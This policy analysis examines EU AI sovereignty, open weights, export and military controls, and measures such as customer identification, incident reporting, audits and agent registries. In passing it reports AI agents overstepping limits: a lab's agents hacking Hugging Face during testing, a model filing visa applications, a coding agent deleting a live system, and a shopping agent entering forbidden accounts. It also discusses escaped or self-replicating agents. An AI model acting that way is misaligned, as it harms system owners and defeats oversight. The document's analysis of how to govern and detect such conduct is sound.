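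In July the EU set aside €10 billion for seven AI gigafactories, data centres large enough to train leading models (ABC News, *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). At EU leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen expected the seven to attract about €30 billion in all. She put the cost of wider technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more and promised a financing proposal for the next meeting (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). But the plan had stalled in a dispute over the EU's 2028–2034 budget (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, 2026). Ireland, which hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, has stressed that Europe should stay open to trusted partners.

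At a summit in Paris on 2 December, seven EU member states and the European Commission launched a non-profit research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists the German firm Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD among its founding partners. Governments plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year, and the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). Mistral and ASML also agreed to develop computing capacity together. The Commission is preparing a fund that could buy shares in AI companies (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). In June, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thought the EU was unlikely to take stakes in AI laboratories (Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026).

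A hundred million GPU-hours equals about 11,400 chips running all year. At the rate used earlier for an H100, that is enough for one 10^26-operation training run a year, with 30 million hours left over. xAI's data centre in Memphis already had about 200,000 chips in 2025. The new laboratory is meant to look for ideas beyond today's language models, so it does not need to match xAI's scale, but it also cannot quickly supply a replacement for Mythos 5.

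The gigafactories are larger, but the 15% target is much harder to reach than it sounds because the rest of the world is building too. Even if global AI computing power only doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold in four years, and Europe would need 48 times its present capacity (3 × 16) to triple its share. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The remaining 16-fold increase would have to come from more efficient chips and from using more of each building for AI.

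In its July plan, the European Commission accepted that frontier capability would require hundreds of billions of euros and that public money could cover only part of that. The money committed so far could pay for good research, some independent computing power and models slightly less capable than the best, but it is far from enough for parity with the United States.

### Open weights and armed groups

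The July plan recommends open models to European defenders, but in the same plan officials expect criminals to gain easier access to frontier capabilities as open models improve. Both statements are correct, because defenders and criminals can use the same models. The weights released by the start-up in Nantes let a hospital keep working if American providers cut off access, but they also equip any armed group that downloads them.

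A European open model that is weaker than the best Chinese one would give armed groups almost nothing they don't already have. It would also add little to Europe's independence, apart from better coverage of European languages and more trust in its makers. If a European model were the strongest open model in the world, Europe would gain a new capability, but so would everyone else, including armed groups, as soon as it was released. The Commission has already given computing time to a consortium called EUROPA to build an advanced open model in all 24 official EU languages, so Europe may face this trade-off within a few years.

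Europe can avoid part of the problem, because it must hold a model's weights to be independent of a foreign cut-off but need not publish them. A European company could keep a strong model on servers in several member states and give hospitals, network operators and governments access under European law. It could publish the weights later, once testers had examined the model and defenders had used it to repair the flaws it could find. Outside auditors, whose access worries the French council, could study the weights under supervision.

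Closed European models would create the same dependence on a smaller scale inside the Union, with some member states relying on others for access. In March 2020 Germany banned exports of protective masks and France requisitioned its own, and other member states went short until the bans were lifted. A Latvian hospital might reasonably prefer to keep a copy of a model on its own server rather than rely on a French promise of access. This is a good reason to publish moderately capable models and to place copies of stronger ones with several governments, although each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

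### American controls and European ones

The German Marshall Fund argues that an export control regime for frontier AI cannot work without allies such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which control key parts of the chip supply chain. It considers the existing regimes too slow and wants a coalition that agrees on access, safety and controls. At a G7 meeting in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked for a similar coalition led by the United States.

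Greater European autonomy could weaken such a system. If Washington restricted a model that is very good at attacking power grids and a European company sold a similar one without restrictions, the American control would mainly move customers to Europe. Bargaining with lithography licences would also weaken it. If the Dutch government approved or refused a machine according to how Washington treated European users of Claude, other countries would have little reason to believe the licences had anything to do with weapons.

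Because Europe depends on American technology, American policy already limits which customers European data centres and ASML can serve. European officials may be half-hearted about enforcing a control list that the United States wrote for its own rivalry with China, and companies will look for ways round it. With more technology of its own, Europe could more easily refuse controls it thinks mistaken and ask for others, such as limits on sales of surveillance tools.

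Whether European autonomy harms non-proliferation depends on the danger in question. Europe and the United States both want to stop armed groups from getting help with nerve agents, and neither gains commercially from lax controls. Their interests diverge over ordinary trade with China. Separate agreements on the two subjects would make it easier to keep cooperating on armed groups during a dispute over chips. The June order did the opposite by applying a security control to allies and rivals alike.

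### Military AI outside the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3)), whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. This exemption rests on the same treaty rule on national security that limits the EU's authority over export licences.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. The Act does not apply to vehicle-recognition software for drones that a company sells only to the French army, but it does apply if the company also sells the software to a fire service or the police, because civilian use and law enforcement are within its scope. An army system comes under the Act once officials lend it to the police. The exclusion also refers to AI *systems*, not models, so a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market still has to meet the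 rules for models, even if soldiers are among its users.

Several other bodies of law govern the excluded uses, none of them as detailed as the Act:

- National law and parliaments decide what each country's forces and intelligence services may do.
- The law of armed conflict applies to any weapon. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds every EU member, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. States carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish them.
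- The European Defence Fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control over the choice of target. A member state can still develop one with its own money.
- NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, but they are not legally binding.

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention also excludes national defence. The July plan adds a working group in which the Commission, the European Defence Agency, ENISA and member states will discuss the security risks of using frontier models in defence, but it does not give the group power to make rules.

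A single EU law on military AI would require governments to give up control they have always kept, and the Geneva talks suggest that they do not agree on what it should contain. But without such a law, one member state could buy a targeting system that another considers unlawful, and their troops might then use it in the same operation. The lack of a law matters less for armed groups, because a militia that builds a targeting system would ignore the AI Act anyway, and criminal law already covers what it does with the weapon.

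### What autonomy would buy against private attackers and AI agents

A European frontier laboratory would give other states less leverage over European governments, because a government that can fall back on its own model has less to fear from losing access to a foreign one such as Claude. The laboratory would not take away the models available to criminal gangs, which could still use them to attack a hospital.

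Strategic autonomy could still help the hospital's defenders indirectly, because they would keep their tools if there were another order like June's. An open model would be enough for many tasks, as it was for Hugging Face's investigation in July.

Europe also needs to be able to test models itself. In 2027, the Commission plans to support a European centre for evaluating AI models, because most of the organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of the most powerful models, fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers also cover American companies and do not depend on Europe having a frontier model of its own.

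If an AI agent has no operator, the host state has to get it disconnected, so the location of the servers matters more than who owns them. German authorities can give orders to an American-owned data centre in Frankfurt, but a European-owned one in Singapore is mainly under Singapore's jurisdiction. More data centres in Europe would put more machines under European jurisdiction, but would also give an escaped agent more places to run. Having frontier laboratories in Europe would add another risk, because if one lost control of a test, as OpenAI did, its government would face the questions about due diligence that July's intrusion raised for the US government.

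American companies hold most of the information about such incidents, and their staff are the first to see misuse of their models. If Europe pursued autonomy in a way that led these companies and European agencies to share less, it would be worse protected against private attackers, even if it had less to fear from a cut-off. The German Marshall Fund found that trust between European and American cyber specialists had survived the June order.

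The measures that help most against private attackers cost much less than gigafactories. The July plan prioritises repairing software faster, because AI now finds flaws more quickly than people fix them, and maintaining the open-source components that critical infrastructure relies on. The EU is spending about €200 million on AI for cybersecurity and on the security of AI itself in its current budget period, less than 1% of what it hopes to raise for gigafactories.

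## Controls placed on companies, infrastructure and AI agents

Controls on whoever supplies or hosts a capability need not depend on each user's nationality the way the June order against Anthropic did. For example, a cloud company can check its customers' identities wherever they live, and a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order from anyone. By the end of 2026, six such controls had reached very different legal stages.

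| Measure | Who must act | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Cloud and model companies | No general duty | Federal rule proposed in 2024, apparently never finished |
| Protection of model weights | Developers | Binding for the most powerful models | No general federal duty; California makes large developers publish their practices |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers | Proposed in 2025 | Mostly voluntary |
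| Incident reporting | Developers | Binding for the most powerful models | Binding in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Outside audits | Developers | Part of a voluntary code | Voluntary federal accord; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Agent registration | Companies that run agents | No general duty | No general duty |

### Customer identification

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies renting out computing power check who their customers are, much as banks must before opening an account. According to the National Law Review, each American provider would need a written programme for verifying the identity of foreign customers. Providers and their foreign resellers would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted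 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and the department does not appear to have finalised it since.

The November 2026 remote-access rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but only to find companies from listed countries. The EU has no general rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Since August 2026, prosecutors in one member state have been able to order a provider in another to hand over a customer's details within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, but this helps only if the customer gave true details.

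The American proposal covers only foreign customers, so an American extortionist could still rent servers without a check. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal had no coherent scope, set thin standards and misjudged which companies hold customer information. The last objection is serious because a cloud company that sells capacity in bulk to a reseller may not know who the reseller's customers are.

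Model companies mostly decide for themselves whom to check. OpenAI, for example, has asked organisations for an official identity document before giving them API access to some of its advanced models. Such checks do more against bulk abuse than against a single criminal. If a verified account in someone else's name cost $50 on the black market, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to distillation would have cost $1.2 million, while an extortionist who needed only one account would pay $50.

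### Protecting model weights

Developers guard model weights by encrypting them, limiting which staff and programs can read them, and watching for large transfers. They can also cap the rate at which a server sends data out. At 10 megabits per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 18 days to transfer instead of a few hours, which gives security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. The cap does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

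In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described five levels of protection for AI model weights. The lowest stops amateurs, and the highest would withstand the best-funded state agencies. RAND thought the highest level would take years of investment and probably help from governments.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. The United States has no comparable federal requirement. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and can penalise those that break their published rules.

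These measures protect only the file that contains a model's weights. A competitor can still copy part of the model's capability through distillation, and the measures have no effect once a developer has published the weights.

### Screening DNA orders

A company that makes synthetic DNA can use software to compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it, such as vaccine research. Members of the main industry group have agreed to screen orders this way, but suppliers outside the group can save money by not doing so.

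US rules from 2024 required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Federal law still does not seem to require every supplier to screen orders. The European Commission proposed a screening requirement in its Biotech Act of December 2025, but the Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted the act yet.

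Voluntary screening of DNA orders has performed badly. In an experiment MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI design tools can also rewrite a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that screening software had missed such redesigns. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A laboratory with its own DNA-printing machine may not need a supplier at all, so the machines would also have to screen the sequences they print.

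### Incident reports

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

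The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the time limits: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. (The Act contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems.)

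A deadline can start only when the company knows what has happened. OpenAI took about a week to recognise that its own agents were behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face. A 72-hour limit counted from then would have expired on 23 July, ten days after the intrusion ended.

The definitions may matter more than the deadlines. Most of California's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that California's law did not require a report. The European code covers cyberattacks more clearly, but the AI Act regulates models on the EU market, and an unreleased research model did most of the hacking.

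The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also told laboratories in October to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

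### Outside audits

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. On 3 December the White House published dates for it:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
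- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The White House says the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The July intrusion largely fits that description. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, even on 31 December.

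Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Illinois already has a law requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. In the EU, signatories of the code of practice agree to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and the Commission can carry out its own evaluations.

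The accord leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, and the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models. Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, a year before Enron collapsed in a fraud. An auditor paid by the AI laboratory it audits would face the same conflict of interest, with less settled standards to apply.

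### Registering AI agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that when one company's AI agent contacts another company's system, existing protocols can show that the agent exists and that somebody gave it technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company. A machine-readable legal document would set out what the agent may do, and software would check each act against it as the agent works. The responsible party could revoke the agent's authority.

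If an AI agent tried to buy laboratory chemicals, the supplier's system would look up the agent's registry entry and find the company responsible for the agent. It would refuse the order if the agent had no authority to buy chemicals. Without a registry, the supplier may have only an email address and a payment card to identify the buyer.

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general registry of this kind. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems and requires companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Neither rule enables a supplier to identify the company behind a particular agent.

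An agent can also use a website as a person would, without identifying itself, or use a stolen registration. The scheme would therefore depend on how many services refused unregistered agents and how well those services could detect them. Blycha and colleagues name participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

### Three situations

| Measure | Criminal using a commercial model | Company's agent exceeding its instructions | Copied model on private hardware |
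|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Helps, unless the account is stolen | Helps trace the company | No help |
| Weight security | Keeps the criminal dependent on the provider | Can stop the agent copying itself | Helps only before the copy exists |
| DNA screening | Helps if the plan needs ordered DNA | Same | Same |
| Incident reporting | Helps if the provider notices | Helps warn other targets | Usually nobody to report |
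| Outside audits | Can test the safeguards | Can test containment | No help |
| Agent registration | Little help | Identifies who must answer | Helps only where services refuse unregistered agents |

Commercial providers can monitor their customers for criminals, close those accounts and pass records to the police. Identifying customers makes the records more useful, and auditors can check whether providers are doing the monitoring.

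The measures fit a company's own agent even better, because the company is easy to find and courts already have ways to hold it responsible. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers how the main US computer crime law would treat an agent that breaks into a system. If the user told the agent to break in, the law would treat it as the user's tool. If the user gave vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court might ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable, and deliberate ignorance may not be a defence. If nobody could have foreseen the intrusion, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent.

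Civil cases are easier to bring. A new California law generally prevents defendants from avoiding liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. A judge found that Amazon would probably win some of its claims against the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon had forbidden it. The judge issued an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

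Alston & Bird advise companies to keep an inventory of their agents and logs of permissions, instructions and tool use. These records would make incident reports quicker and audits more meaningful. Testing before release is not enough. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

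Nearly all of these measures stop working when someone runs a copied model on their own machine. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of evidence that might reveal an AI system outside human control. They found that outsiders can see less of this evidence as a model moves from the cloud to private hardware. They consider traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models the most reliable place to look. This works for an agent that depends on a closed model, but not for one that uses an open-weight model on a private server. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre, citing research that Anthropic published in October.

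DNA screening is the exception in the table because the supplier does not need to know which model, if any, the customer used. A private copy of a model is hard to find while it is only computing, but to cause harm it usually has to order something, move money or enter someone else's network. The supplier, bank or network owner can then refuse the order, payment or access.

### The case for resilience

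In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad mix of defences and call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, the most neglected part of that mix.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out the argument more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary limits on what companies may release. They object that non-proliferation depends on a single barrier. With open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, that barrier delays proliferation by a few months, and governments would need ever more intrusive powers to maintain it. A cheaper way of training models could make it fail suddenly. Better-defended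 hospitals and networks, by contrast, help wherever an attack comes from.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main evidence from software security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program strange inputs until it fails. Defenders used these tools too, and had the advantage of deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and small businesses use AI to find flaws in their own systems, and to reward people who report flaws. For biology, they propose better DNA screening, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts look for gaps.

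The weak point is the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. Suppose an organisation repairs half of its remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is:

E = 2^(−t/30)

If attackers need five days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, 89% of the organisation's machines are still exposed. If AI cuts this to one day, 98% are exposed. The difference is small because the organisation repairs its machines slowly. To have only 10% exposed on the fifth day, it would have to halve the number of exposed machines every day and a half. These figures are invented, but they suggest that defenders would gain more from faster repairs than from delaying attackers' tools by a few months.

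Biological defences can lag even further behind. The first Covid vaccine approved after large trials took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut that to 100 days. If cases doubled every week, ten would become about 200,000 in that time. Wastewater testing, protective masks and stocks of broad antiviral drugs would have to limit the damage until a vaccine was ready.

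The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence, as computer worms did in the early years of the internet, and that restrictions may help in the short run. Its disagreement with Thompson is therefore partly about how governments should use the time gained from restrictions. Even a short delay is worthwhile if they use it for repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government will manage this easily, since resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many bodies. The Commerce Department needed only one letter to take Fable 5 offline, but it could not update every hospital's computers that way.

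### Privacy, cost and the power of large firms

Identity checks create new targets for thieves. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents. AI companies also hold people's conversations, so linking every account to a passport would let a thief or a government see who asked what. Companies could reduce this risk by checking only users who want the most dangerous capabilities and deleting the documents afterwards.

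Verifying 100 million users at an assumed $1 each would cost $100 million, which a leading laboratory could afford. An audit or a security team costs a small developer proportionately more, because much of the work is the same whatever the company's size. Lawmakers have responded with exemptions such as New York's revenue threshold, so a start-up with little revenue can fall outside the law even if its model is dangerous.

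The same measures give large firms more influence over who may use AI. Anthropic chose which defenders could use Mythos 5 first, subject to the government's later list, and a hospital outside the programme had no obvious way to appeal. Large firms also control access to evidence, since Bollinger and colleagues note that much of the most informative material, such as records of a model's behaviour, is proprietary. They want independent monitors funded from outside the industry, and agreements that require infrastructure companies to share data. That would limit the firms' power, but more people would see users' data.

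All of these measures need a state to enforce them. A customer who lies to a cloud company has little to fear unless the police will investigate, and a criminal can look for a host in a country where the police won't. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to ransomware gangs. The sanctions could cut it off from banks and customers but could not shut down its machines in Russia. Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam the same week.
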